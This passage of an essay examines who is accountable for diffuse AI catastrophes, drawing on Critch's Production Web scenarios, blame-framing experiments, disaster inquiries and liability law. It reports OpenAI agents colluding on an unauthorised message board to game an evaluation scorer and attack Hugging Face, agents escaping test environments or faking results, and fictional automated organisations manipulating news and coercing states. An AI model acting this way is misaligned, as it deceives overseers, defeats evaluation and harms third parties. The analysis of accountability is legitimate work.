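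The boards are a partial exception because they could act without anyone else's cooperation. A director can ask her own company's software for an explanation, record that she didn't get one, and tell the shareholders. In version 1a, the directors become worried only after full mechanisation, and Critch doesn't specify whether they could still legally dismiss the software or wind up the company. If they could, they still had a chance to act after they thought it was too late. If they had already given up these rights, they are responsible for that decision, even though they were helpless afterwards.

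"Someone else would have done it" is an unusually good excuse for the banks, because Critch wrote out both what happens if they automate and what happens if they don't, and humans lose control either way. But even a bank that couldn't keep its customers could have told a regulator what it saw before they left, and early payment records might have been valuable.

The regulators can point to the law as their excuse. In Critch's story, the law relies on the *consumer welfare standard*, under which authorities judge a company's conduct mainly by its effects on consumers, such as the prices they pay. Companies that sell excellent goods for almost nothing look harmless by this standard. That excuses an official who has to apply the standard, but it leaves legislators responsible, because they could have changed it. Legislators are the most important actors that Critch doesn't mention separately.

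States that loosen their rules come closest to knowing what they are doing. In version 1c, other governments are already demanding reports from the companies, so the loosening states can see which checks they are giving up. They want growth and don't intend to end human control. Under McKeown's definition, this makes their contribution avoidable instead of deliberate, although on Bratman's distinction they may have knowingly brought about the loss of oversight. Critch doesn't specify which countries go first. Poor countries that nobody else will invest in would have the kind of excuse Young was willing to consider, but if one of the largest economies went first, it would have hardly any excuse, because others had to follow it.

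Deliberate injustice is easiest to find in version 1d, but the obvious culprits there are machines. The automated organisations buy off homeowners and run anonymous news sites that select stories favourable to the organisations. If human partners or investors approved these tactics, they were deliberately protecting an arrangement that benefited them. Critch mentions construction firms, mining companies and others that make deals with the organisations, but does not say what any of them knew. If no human approved the tactics, McKeown's category applies only if the organisations themselves are agents that can be blamed, which is doubtful.

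In the same version, ignorance excuses some people but not others. Most of the public doesn't notice how much of the economy the automated organisations influence. Well-connected executives do, because they talk to one another, and so do government agencies with surveillance powers. Consumers who read only the selected news can reasonably say they didn't know. A homeowner who accepts a yacht may have some idea why it was offered, but refusing it would have achieved little unless many neighbours refused too. An intelligence agency that saw the change and warned nobody would have neither excuse, though Critch doesn't say whether any agency warned its government. He does say that governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the organisations appear to be doing good.

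Near the end of every version, the injustice is pure or nearly so. The facilities are too well defended to shut down, and in 1d lethal drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons, which is clear compulsion. Version 1c is less clear, because its governments could still choose civil war. McKeown's division doesn't settle how terrible a remedy must be before the powerful count as unable to provide it. Even if nobody could have acted by this stage, a government that loosened its rules years earlier is still answerable for that choice, just as a driver who can no longer stop in time is answerable for having driven too fast.

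## Whether accounts that name no one change who is held responsible

Readers who go through the Production Web role by role can find people to blame, but few will take the trouble. The complaint's second premise is that the rest will conclude that nobody could have prevented the catastrophe, or that nobody is to blame for it. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on small accidents, and political scientists have tested one on television news. Official inquiries into real disasters are another kind of evidence, because their writers also had to choose how much to write about people and how much about processes.

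### The napkin and the candle

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In both, a Mrs Smith gets up from the table after dinner. In the first, she flops her napkin onto a candle, ignites it, topples the candle and overturns the table. In the second, the napkin flops onto the candle and ignites, the candle topples and the table overturns. The first account is *agentive*, meaning that a person is the subject of the verbs that describe the damage. The two accounts otherwise use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The students rated Mrs Smith's blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

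In another experiment, 179 students read the same accounts, learned that an independent panel had rated her blame as low, medium or high, and only had to set the payment. Finally, 589 people recruited online judged a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which part of Janet Jackson's costume came off during a dance move by Justin Timberlake. They divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance, and said how much of a $550,000 fine each party should have paid.

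| Average judgment | Agentive account | Non-agentive account |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Mrs Smith's payment | $935 | $689 |
| Mrs Smith's payment when a panel had already rated her blame | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
| Chance's share of the blame | 34% | 43% |
| Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

Many of the people who judged Timberlake also watched a video of the incident, before or after reading about it. The wording affected them too, so seeing an event for oneself doesn't seem to protect much against its influence.

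When the account didn't make Timberlake the subject, he lost about eight percentage points of blame and chance gained about nine. Jackson's share hardly changed, and neither did the fine people wanted for CBS, the network that broadcast the show. This supports the complaint, because the blame shifted to chance instead of to a larger organisation. But most of the blame stayed where it was. People still rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4 out of 7 and said she should pay $689 when the account made it sound as if the napkin had ignited by itself.

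The participants may have been reasoning sensibly. When a witness says that the candle toppled, although she could as easily have said that Mrs Smith toppled it, listeners may infer that she doesn't blame Mrs Smith. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that people may pick up such hints. If so, someone who reads that AI systems "spread through the economy" may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the author has considered the companies that sold them and found them not particularly blameworthy.

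Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both restaurant experiments and got the original results with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the Napkin Ignited'*, also reported the finding among American undergraduates, so it looks fairly solid in English, at least for the restaurant story. When Tonković and colleagues tested Croatian students, the agentive account raised blame by less and had no effect on payments in either experiment. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, then tried other accidents in Croatian and found an effect on blame for only some of them.

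The difference between languages could matter in practice. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a Northern California court case in which a Spanish-speaking defendant used a phrase that means roughly "to me it happened that she fell", a normal way to describe an accident in Spanish. The interpreter translated it as "I dropped her", which is normal in English but sounds much more like a confession.

It is harder to find out whether wording has the same effect outside experiments. Fausey and Boroditsky looked at the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. When the record of a killing contained "killed", 65% of cases ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 56% when it contained "died". However, witnesses may have been more willing to say "killed" when the defendant was obviously guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* includes evidence that people choose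 their words this way. Participants who watched somebody cause damage were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs if they thought it was intentional. A similar problem affects *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, in which Zhou, Smith and Lee analysed over 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Writers whom the forum blamed used the passive voice about themselves at a different rate from the others, but they had presumably also behaved differently.

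Agentless stories are also much more complicated than a fire in a restaurant. Mrs Smith is the only suspect, and every reader knows she was holding the napkin. In the Production Web there are thousands of suspects and their contributions are hard to trace, so the wording might matter more because readers have less other evidence to go on. Or it might matter less, since a long story contains many sentences that name an agent and many that don't. Fausey and Boroditsky also note that they did not test the passive voice. "The system was deployed" implies that somebody deployed it, whereas "the system spread" does not. Some of Christiano's sentences are passive, such as the one in which legislation "may be optimized" to look helpful, so the experiments don't apply to them directly.

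### When the AI is the subject

Agentless stories sometimes make the technology the subject of a sentence in place of the developer, as when Christiano writes that "modern ML" deploys policies. Petersen and Almor (2025) tested the effect of such sentences in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. Students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version described the model as the agent, and the other described it as an instrument that people used. The students then rated how responsible the model, the company that made it and the patients were, each on a scale from 1 to 100.

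On average, the 122 students in the final sample gave the company 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43. The average ratings did not differ between the two versions. But many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that suits such data and accounts for each student's experience with AI. In that analysis, students who read about the AI as an agent held the company less responsible. The effect was stronger among students with more experience, who seem to have taken some blame away from the company without shifting it to the AI. Only students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the agent.

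This experiment comes closest to testing the complaint about developers, but its evidence is weak. The result depends on the choice of statistical model, and nobody in the sample was an expert. Half the students rated their own experience with AI at 10 out of 100 or less. Even so, the company got the highest average rating, so the wording mostly didn't keep students from holding it responsible. This was an easy case, though, because the harmful chatbot had a single manufacturer.

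Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that blaming an AI system can be useful. Their article is an opinion piece, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. They accept that a machine can't be morally responsible and that companies may use it to avoid responsibility. But they think the wording of people's complaints can help investigators decide where to look. If a patient says she doesn't know how the system reached its decision, the designers may have failed to make it understandable. If a doctor says he couldn't overrule the system, investigators can find out who took the decision away from him.

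Their example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, whose algorithm allegedly denied elderly patients care that their physicians had approved. The families claim that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's decisions were wrong, but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Being told that "the algorithm refused" evidently didn't stop the families from making a claim against the company, but they had lawyers to help them and an insurer to sue, and readers of a story about the whole economy have neither.

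### A poor family, or poverty

The experiments on single sentences concern how an author describes an event. Agentless stories also differ from other disaster stories in subject, since most are about general conditions rather than particular people. In the 1980s the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied a similar difference in American television news, and his results give some support to defenders of agentless stories.

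In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar distinguished *episodic* news, which presents a problem through a particular case, from *thematic* news, which presents general evidence. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family that can't pay for heating, while a thematic report might cover the national poverty rate and cuts to welfare programmes. Iyengar showed edited news reports to residents of Suffolk County, New York, and gave them questionnaires before and after. To make a report on poverty thematic, he removed every shot of an individual poor person.

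Viewers of the episodic reports were more likely to say that poor people were responsible for their own poverty, while viewers of thematic reports more often blamed society. Springer and Harwood (2023), who summarise the experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, list failed government programmes, the political climate and the state of the economy among the societal causes that viewers blamed. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance on individual cases makes it harder to hold elected officials accountable, because it hides the connection between people's problems and what politicians do.

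Iyengar's evidence suggests that when television news interviews someone who has lost his job, viewers are more likely to blame him than the president. Ronald Reagan expected the opposite when he complained about the networks interviewing an unemployed "fellow out in South Succotash."

If readers of AI stories respond in the same way, an account of how competition changes a whole economy may lead them to demand more from governments than an account of one reckless engineer would. They might reasonably think a general problem needs a law. *Is Anyone Responsible?* therefore seriously challenges the complaint's assumption that a structural explanation leaves readers with nobody to hold responsible.

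It is less clear that a thematic story would lead viewers to demand more from AI companies. In Iyengar's reports on poverty, the individual on the screen was someone suffering from it. In an episodic story about AI, the individual might equally be the chief executive who caused the problem, and viewers who focused on that person would be focusing on the right one. *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) mentions an earlier finding that people are more punitive towards a specific wrongdoer than towards an abstract group of wrongdoers. Naming "OpenAI" or "Google" might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than writing "AI developers".

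Simmons (2019) tested both kinds of account on a case where an individual had done the harm. Participants read about a police officer who had shot someone. The episodic account emphasised his excellent record, while the thematic one described racial differences between the police department and the community. Simmons expected the thematic account to make people blame the officer and his superiors more, but the results were inconclusive. Participants' race and political views significantly affected their judgments. People who already have strong opinions about technology companies may be just as hard to influence.

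Ostfeld and Mutz also criticise the original experiments. Iyengar used real news, so the episodic and thematic reports differed in language, pictures and much else, as well as in whether they featured a particular person. The results varied a good deal between issues. Although Iyengar showed that the reports changed whom people held responsible, the evidence that this changed their opinions of policies and leaders was mostly correlational.

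In their own experiment, which had much better controls, Ostfeld and Mutz gave white Americans stories about immigration policy that were identical except for whether they identified the victims. Identifying a victim made readers more supportive if the victim was very similar to them, and less supportive otherwise. So an AI story about a particular family wouldn't necessarily make readers blame the family. Readers who felt similar to the family might want more done to protect it.

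Thematic accounts aren't necessarily agentless, either. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017), which advises campaigners to use thematic stories, gives a newspaper report on health care in New Hampshire as a model. The report describes a whole system troubled by rising costs and falling insurance coverage. But it also says that doctors, business leaders and government officials must commit themselves to fixing it, and quotes two members of the group that wrote the plan, so readers know whom to ask. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives readers much less of this guidance, because its remedies rarely specify who should carry them out.

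*How Citizens Think about National Issues* distinguishes responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. This is close to the distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. A story could reduce one while increasing the other. Someone who has read Critch might blame developers less for the Production Web than someone who has read about a villain, yet support a law to stop it more strongly. Fausey and Boroditsky measured only blame and payments, and Petersen and Almor measured only responsibility for harm that had already happened, so they would have missed such a change.

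None of these experiments used an AI catastrophe story. A fairly simple direct test would be to write three versions of the Production Web, one with a villain, one with only market forces, and one in which market forces act on named companies and ministries. Researchers could then ask readers who was to blame, who could have prevented the disaster, and what companies and legislators should do now. So far, the experiments suggest only that leaving a person out of the wording tends to reduce the blame that person gets. They have not shown that it makes readers think nobody could have acted.

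### Three commissions

Thompson thinks the choice between people and processes matters a great deal even for official disaster investigators, who have more time than a newspaper reader and the power to demand documents. Thompson compares three American inquiries to show why.

The first is the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Its ten members, five Republicans and five Democrats, interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report in July 2004, which became a bestseller. They wrote that their aim had "not been to assign individual blame" but to give the fullest possible account and identify lessons. Thompson finds this puzzling, since a full account would seem to include who did what. One of the co-chairs later explained that if the report had included a paragraph criticising Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, newspapers would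 have written about nothing else and the commission would have broken apart.

The report says the attacks revealed a "failure of imagination". Its section on management retreats, in Thompson's words, "to the passive voice": information "was not shared", analysis "was not pooled", and effective operations "were not launched". Reformers would need to know which office had the information and which should have received it. Thompson wants to know which decisions individuals made and what alternatives they had, though he doesn't insist on publishing their names, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a job was badly designed or someone did it badly.

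He gives the example of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, who had direct access to President Clinton and his senior officials but less access under President Bush. If Rice and others didn't take Clarke seriously, the remedy might be to appoint better people. If the new arrangement of offices kept his warnings from reaching the president, replacing Rice would have achieved little. "Information was not shared" is true in both cases, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

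Thompson argues that this vagueness weakened the commission's recommendations, which were only loosely connected to its findings. Congress ignored many of them and diluted others. But his evidence doesn't show that the wording was the cause. One of the most specific recommendations was to create a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating the agencies. Congress created the post but didn't give it enough control over budgets and staff. That recommendation was clear, so rivalry between agencies and committees seems a more likely explanation than the passive voice.

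The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was less political. In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed seven people, most of them independent experts. They also avoided blaming individuals but traced the immediate causes to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by three companies: BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Managers let engineers use riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed. Halliburton used a cementing procedure it knew was flawed. Transocean skipped a certification that might have revealed faults in the equipment. When the rig exploded, the workers didn't know who was in charge. The spill response plan included measures to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf.

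The commission connected these mistakes to structural causes. Many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved the companies time and money, and together they cast doubt on safety throughout the industry. The government agency responsible for drilling had to both promote the industry and regulate it, and these tasks conflicted. The report is good evidence that a structural explanation can include decisions. Readers learn that cost pressure was widespread and who gave in to it, so they can demand a change in the regulator as well as compensation from Halliburton.

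The government split the agency into three in 2010 to separate the conflicting tasks. The commission didn't report until 2011, so its clear findings don't explain the split. The comparison with the 9/11 report therefore supports Thompson's view that specific findings are more useful to reformers, but it doesn't show that they led to more reform.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in July 2009, had the opposite problem to the 9/11 commission. Its majority named so many culprits that the dissenting members objected, "When everything is important, nothing is." The possible culprits included mortgage lenders, investment bankers, regulators, economists who promoted free markets, and credit rating agencies. The members also split along party lines, and Democrats tended to blame Wall Street while Republicans tended to blame government and the European economies. Yet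 most of the ten causes the dissenters listed as essential were impersonal forces, such as a worldwide credit bubble.

A long list of culprits is about as unhelpful as an empty one if readers can't tell what each culprit could have done. Thompson shows how to make such a list more useful by examining one item on it, the rating agencies. They gave their best ratings to securities based on very risky mortgages, though some of their own analysts knew the securities were nearly worthless. The investment banks were pressing for high ratings, and Moody's earned almost half its income from such work in the last year before the crash. Still, the agencies were free to downgrade the securities sooner. They had to do it eventually, and by then the damage to everyone was greater. The pressure explains Moody's behavior, but Thompson doesn't accept that the agency had no choice.

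### Perrow and the accident that was not normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow probably had the best theory for excusing the bankers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will occasionally fail disastrously even if everyone works hard to keep them safe. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody expects, and *tightly coupled*, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

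The financial system of 2008 was complex and tightly coupled. Banks owned securities made out of other securities, and when one firm failed, others were in trouble within days. But in *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), Perrow refused to apply his theory. He argued that leading bankers and politicians had been warned of the danger and had shaped the system for their own benefit, including by removing regulations, so its complexity was partly their work.

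Perrow's distinction is a good test for agentless stories. A catastrophe is a normal accident only if the people involved were seriously trying to avoid it. An AI company whose safety team missed an unforeseeable interaction between two systems might qualify. The directors in Critch's reply to Christiano would not, because they cancelled the meetings that were supposed to keep their software under control. Many agentless stories don't describe the precautions people took, so readers can't tell whether the disaster was a normal accident.

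Perrow's argument requires only that enough people with the power to change things understood the danger, not that every banker did. People can reasonably dispute how much the bankers knew, because warnings are easier to find afterwards and some of those who sold the securities also lost fortunes on them.

### Why aviation avoids blame

Aviation provides the best argument against looking for culprits. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the mistake and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

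The US government responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. NASA runs the system because, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, it doesn't regulate pilots and can't punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. If the pilots of the United flight had expected to lose their licences, they would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. Similarly, the purpose of accident investigation under international rules is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame.

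One could defend the 9/11 commission's impersonal report by arguing that officials who expect an inquiry to ruin them will destroy notes, answer through lawyers and blame one another. Investigators may have to avoid blaming individuals to learn what happened. The same would apply to an AI company's engineers, who often know about a dangerous shortcut long before a regulator does.

However, aviation investigators still say who did what, identifying people by role rather than by name. An accident report may say that the captain misread the altitude at 11.09 and that the controller didn't correct him. It has to include these actions, or other crews would learn nothing from it. The investigators leave punishment to someone else. The confidential system's protection also excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. Aviation therefore supports Thompson's position that one can describe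 decisions precisely without trying to punish the people who made them.

It is harder to keep powerful people anonymous, as Thompson admits. There are thousands of airline captains, so a report can describe one without identifying him. But if a report says that the national security adviser ignored a warning, everyone knows who that was. The same is true of the chief executive of an AI company. Confidentiality might help a junior engineer to report a fault, but it can't protect the person who decided to release the product, and there is less reason to protect that person. Inquiries can get evidence from junior staff by protecting them, while still describing what their superiors did with the warnings.

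### What the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could ask

OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing from the report that was important to their conclusions.

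The investigators' report traces the attack on Hugging Face to both the agents and the design of the test. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of the activity on the message board concerned challenges described as "impossible" in a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack grew out of this work, and the investigators thought the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. This makes the agents' behaviour less mysterious, but it also connects the attack to the people who chose the challenges, decided that a program would mark them, and gave the agents enough freedom to attack another company.

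The investigators had no mandate to determine who was responsible. Redwood Research explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and that all other questions were out of scope. So readers can't expect the report to cover who approved the test, what managers knew, or whether anyone had raised concerns. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had said in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

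That date could affect how much OpenAI is to blame. If staff noticed the boards in May and let the agents continue, the company could hardly plead ignorance about what the agents did in July. If nobody noticed for two months, the question would be who was responsible for monitoring the agents and what those people were looking at. Even an accurate history of the agents' messages in one week of July can't settle either question.

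The 9/11 commissioners investigated individuals but chose not to judge them. Here OpenAI, the company under investigation, had agreed beforehand which questions the outside investigators would examine. That is a more serious limitation, because a critical reader of the 9/11 report can still discover that senior FBI officials in Washington ignored warnings from their field officers. It would be unfair to blame the investigators, since OpenAI didn't pay them for the report, they published the limits of their agreement, and some independent evidence is better than none.

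Wijk and colleagues write that "OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack", which makes the agents the subject of the sentence. If Petersen and Almor are right, this wording could make readers hold OpenAI less responsible. But the agents did coordinate the attack, and saying only that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face would wrongly suggest that its employees ordered it. Readers can at least learn from "OpenAI agents" whose agents they were, which they can't from "modern ML".

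METR has since asked for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents, much as aviation does with near misses, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which should help them explain why an agent misbehaved. They would also need to question the company's staff and read their messages to find out why the company gave the agent the opportunity.

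## Claims on developers and states when causation is diffuse

A good deal of existing law doesn't fit the complaint's fourth premise, that accountability needs an identified party who could have acted. Judges have allowed claims against hunters and drug companies, and have ordered a government to cut emissions, without first finding one party whose restraint would have averted the harm. Even a full investigation of an AI catastrophe might find that no single company or government could have prevented it, and under the fourth premise nobody would then be accountable. AI catastrophes are harder than the cases judges have dealt with, mainly because the worst of them would leave nobody to sue or be sued.

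### Naming the overseers in advance

Thompson would appoint overseers to watch for an organisation's structural defects, so that it is clear in advance who has to answer if something goes wrong. He calls this *prospective design responsibility*.

He looks forward because anyone searching for the designers of a bad structure usually meets the problem of many hands again. Many people's decisions shaped the structure over a long time, and some of those people have left. Others knew about a defect but couldn't fix it, or could have fixed it but didn't know.

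The overseers must be independent and know how the organisation works. They then can't plead either of the two excuses that Thompson recognises, compulsion and ignorance.

Knowledge tends to undermine an overseer's independence, since the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. At the American agency that regulated offshore drilling, top officials had close ties to the oil companies and could expect jobs there later. Thompson suggests adding a council of citizens, who would give more weight to the public and be readier to challenge the experts. Alaska got such a council after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but a bill to require them in other regions failed in Congress.

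He also describes a plan to address the credit rating agencies' conflict of interest, which arose because the banks selling risky securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Under the plan, an independent board would assign an agency to each new security, and the bank would pay whether or not it liked the rating. The Senate adopted the plan, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

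AI evaluation has much the same conflict. Evaluators with the employee-like access Amodei proposed in September 2026 would learn a great deal. But a company that invites them in can stop inviting them, or can decide beforehand what they may examine, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. A board could instead assign the evaluators and set their questions, with the companies paying for the work.

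Each evaluator would still be watching only one company. She might discover that it has halved its testing time because a rival is about to release a model, but she would have no authority over the rival. An office would also have to oversee the competition between companies, notice when all of them are skimping on the same precaution, and report it to a legislature that can bind them all. One country could create such an office for the developers on its territory, but an office covering both American and Chinese developers would need an agreement between the two governments.

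### Liability without fault

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable. Among other remedies, she recommended *strict liability* for some defective software. Under strict liability, a producer must compensate anyone its product injures, even if nobody can show that the producer was careless.

Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, applied them to machine learning. The first is that many hands are involved, since one team collects the data, another trains the model, and both may build on a different company's model. The second is that people treat errors as unavoidable "bugs". The third is that they blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth is that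 companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If a patient complains that it missed hers, its makers can call the miss an unlucky bug. If she doesn't accept that, they can say the system is working as specified, because it was always going to miss some tumours. They can go back and forth between these answers indefinitely. Under strict liability neither answer would help them, because the patient wouldn't have to prove fault. Cooper and colleagues argue for placing this liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, so that they have a reason to take extraordinary care and the victim no longer bears the bad luck.

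However, strict liability only removes the need to prove fault, so the patient must still show that the system caused her injury. Legislators also have to decide who should pay if one company trained the underlying model, another adapted it and a hospital ran it. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, which is plausible for a tumour but much less so for humanity's gradual loss of control over the economy.

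Paying compensation for a harm is also different from answering for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against conflating responsibility with liability, and a company that settles a claim quietly may never explain what happened. Cooper and colleagues point out that a court, regulator or parliament may call people to account for a harm they did not directly cause, because they can explain it or because of the position they hold. For example, a chief executive can have to answer for something that happened before she arrived. This kind of accountability requires an identified party, as the complaint assumes, but that party need not have been able to prevent the harm.

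Nissenbaum's recommendation has had little success in the United States. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, writes that existing law does not generally make developers compensate others for economic losses from bad code. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* adds that courts long ago threw out the disclaimers that protected makers of physical products, but those in software contracts still stand. Most reform proposals would make developers pay for security flaws that hackers exploit, but not for other flaws. Musser thinks this is the wrong focus, partly because the distinction is technically ambiguous. These proposals would also not cover the Production Web, which could happen without hackers.

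Companies can also shift responsibility to their customers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, criticise OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. They accept that some users, such as lawyers who cite invented cases, deserve blame, but they prefer compensation, product recalls and new laws to more shaming of individuals. Unlike compensation, a recall can come before the worst of the damage, but only if the company still controls the product, which CoinMart no longer did.

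### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

In 1948 the Supreme Court of California decided the case of a man who was shot in the eye when two hunters fired carelessly in his direction. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. Under the usual rule he would have got nothing, because he couldn't prove which hunter had caused the injury. The court instead required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused it, and otherwise held both *jointly and severally liable*, which means that the victim can collect the whole sum from either.

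If the same rule applied to the five laboratories that each deploy a dangerous system, each would owe the full damages, although its degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure is only 1/5. This is harsh, but it would give each laboratory a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it might have to pay for their mistakes. A laboratory might even lobby for rules that bind all five.

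The rule for the hunters works when everyone who might have caused the harm is in court, which was not the case in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed a bladder tumour, which she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could find out whose pills her mother had taken. The appeal involved only five of those companies, and possibly none of them had made the pills.

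The court let the case go ahead under a new rule, *market-share liability*. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay damages in proportion to its own share unless it can prove that it didn't make the pills in question. Suppose five companies sold 40%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the DES, and a jury awards a woman $1 million. They pay $400,000, $200,000, $150,000, $100,000 and $50,000. She loses the other $100,000 unless somebody brings the remaining sellers into the case, because the Supreme Court of California later held, in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), that companies owe only their own shares. She also can't simply sue whichever company is easiest to find, because the same court decided in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that 10% of sales was not a substantial share.

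The dissenting judges in the DES case objected that a company might have to pay a woman it had very probably not harmed. That is true, since there is a 95% chance that a company with 5% of the market didn't make her mother's pills. But over many cases, each company pays about as much as it would if it paid only for the injuries it caused. If 1,000 women each win $1 million, a company with 40% of the market probably injured about 400 of them. With perfect records, it would pay those 400 women $1 million each, for a total of $400 million. Under the new rule, it pays the same total by giving all 1,000 women $400,000 each.

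An AI catastrophe might happen only once, so no other cases would correct an error in dividing damages by market share. Market-share liability also assumes that a single unidentified company injured each victim. In the Production Web, many companies contribute to the same harm, and the court would have to decide which share to measure. A company with 2% of AI sales might have built the system that did most of the damage. Market shares would make more sense for many small harms, such as frauds by AI agents that nobody can trace to a developer, though AI models differ from one another far more than batches of DES did. Even for DES, only a handful of courts adopted the rule and others denounced it, according to *An Examination of the Legal and Ethical Public Policy Consideration Underlying DES*.

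Sindell's lawyers also made two other arguments, which failed for DES but are relevant to AI. One was that the companies had acted *in concert*. Courts have held people liable for taking part in a drag race, for example, because the drivers encourage one another to do something dangerous. The Supreme Court of California distinguished a shared plan, which can be unspoken, from copying what others in the industry do. The DES companies had relied on one another's tests and imitated one another's marketing, and the court didn't think this was enough. AI companies that speed up because their rivals do are probably also just reacting to one another, even though an "AI race" sounds like a drag race.

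The other argument came from a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite. Six manufacturers made up practically the whole American industry. They followed a common safety standard and had left some safety work to their trade association, so a federal court was willing to treat them as jointly controlling the risk. The court warned that this could be unfair in an industry with countless small producers, and the judges in the DES case rejected the argument partly because DES had 200 manufacturers.

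The leading AI developers are few enough for this theory to apply to them. But the theory could discourage them from agreeing on safety standards, because cooperating on safety was part of what exposed the blasting-cap makers to a joint claim. Close regulation might also weaken the theory. The judges in the DES case thought it would be unfair to make a company pay for another's product on the ground that it had followed industry standards, when the government had largely set those standards.

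### When nobody can pay for the damage

Liability rules threaten to make companies pay after the harm, and the threat gets weaker as the harm gets larger. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. If releasing the system first is worth $50 billion, the company gains by releasing it, even though the expected damage is 20 times that amount. Making five such companies jointly liable would raise the money available to $5 trillion, but that is only 5% of the damage, and no company would pay anything if everybody died.

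Insurance is the usual answer to large risks. The Supreme Court of California quoted an earlier opinion that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. If insurers had to cover AI developers, they would charge careless developers more before any accident happened. But no insurer could pay out $100 trillion, so premiums would reflect only the smaller disasters that insurers could afford.

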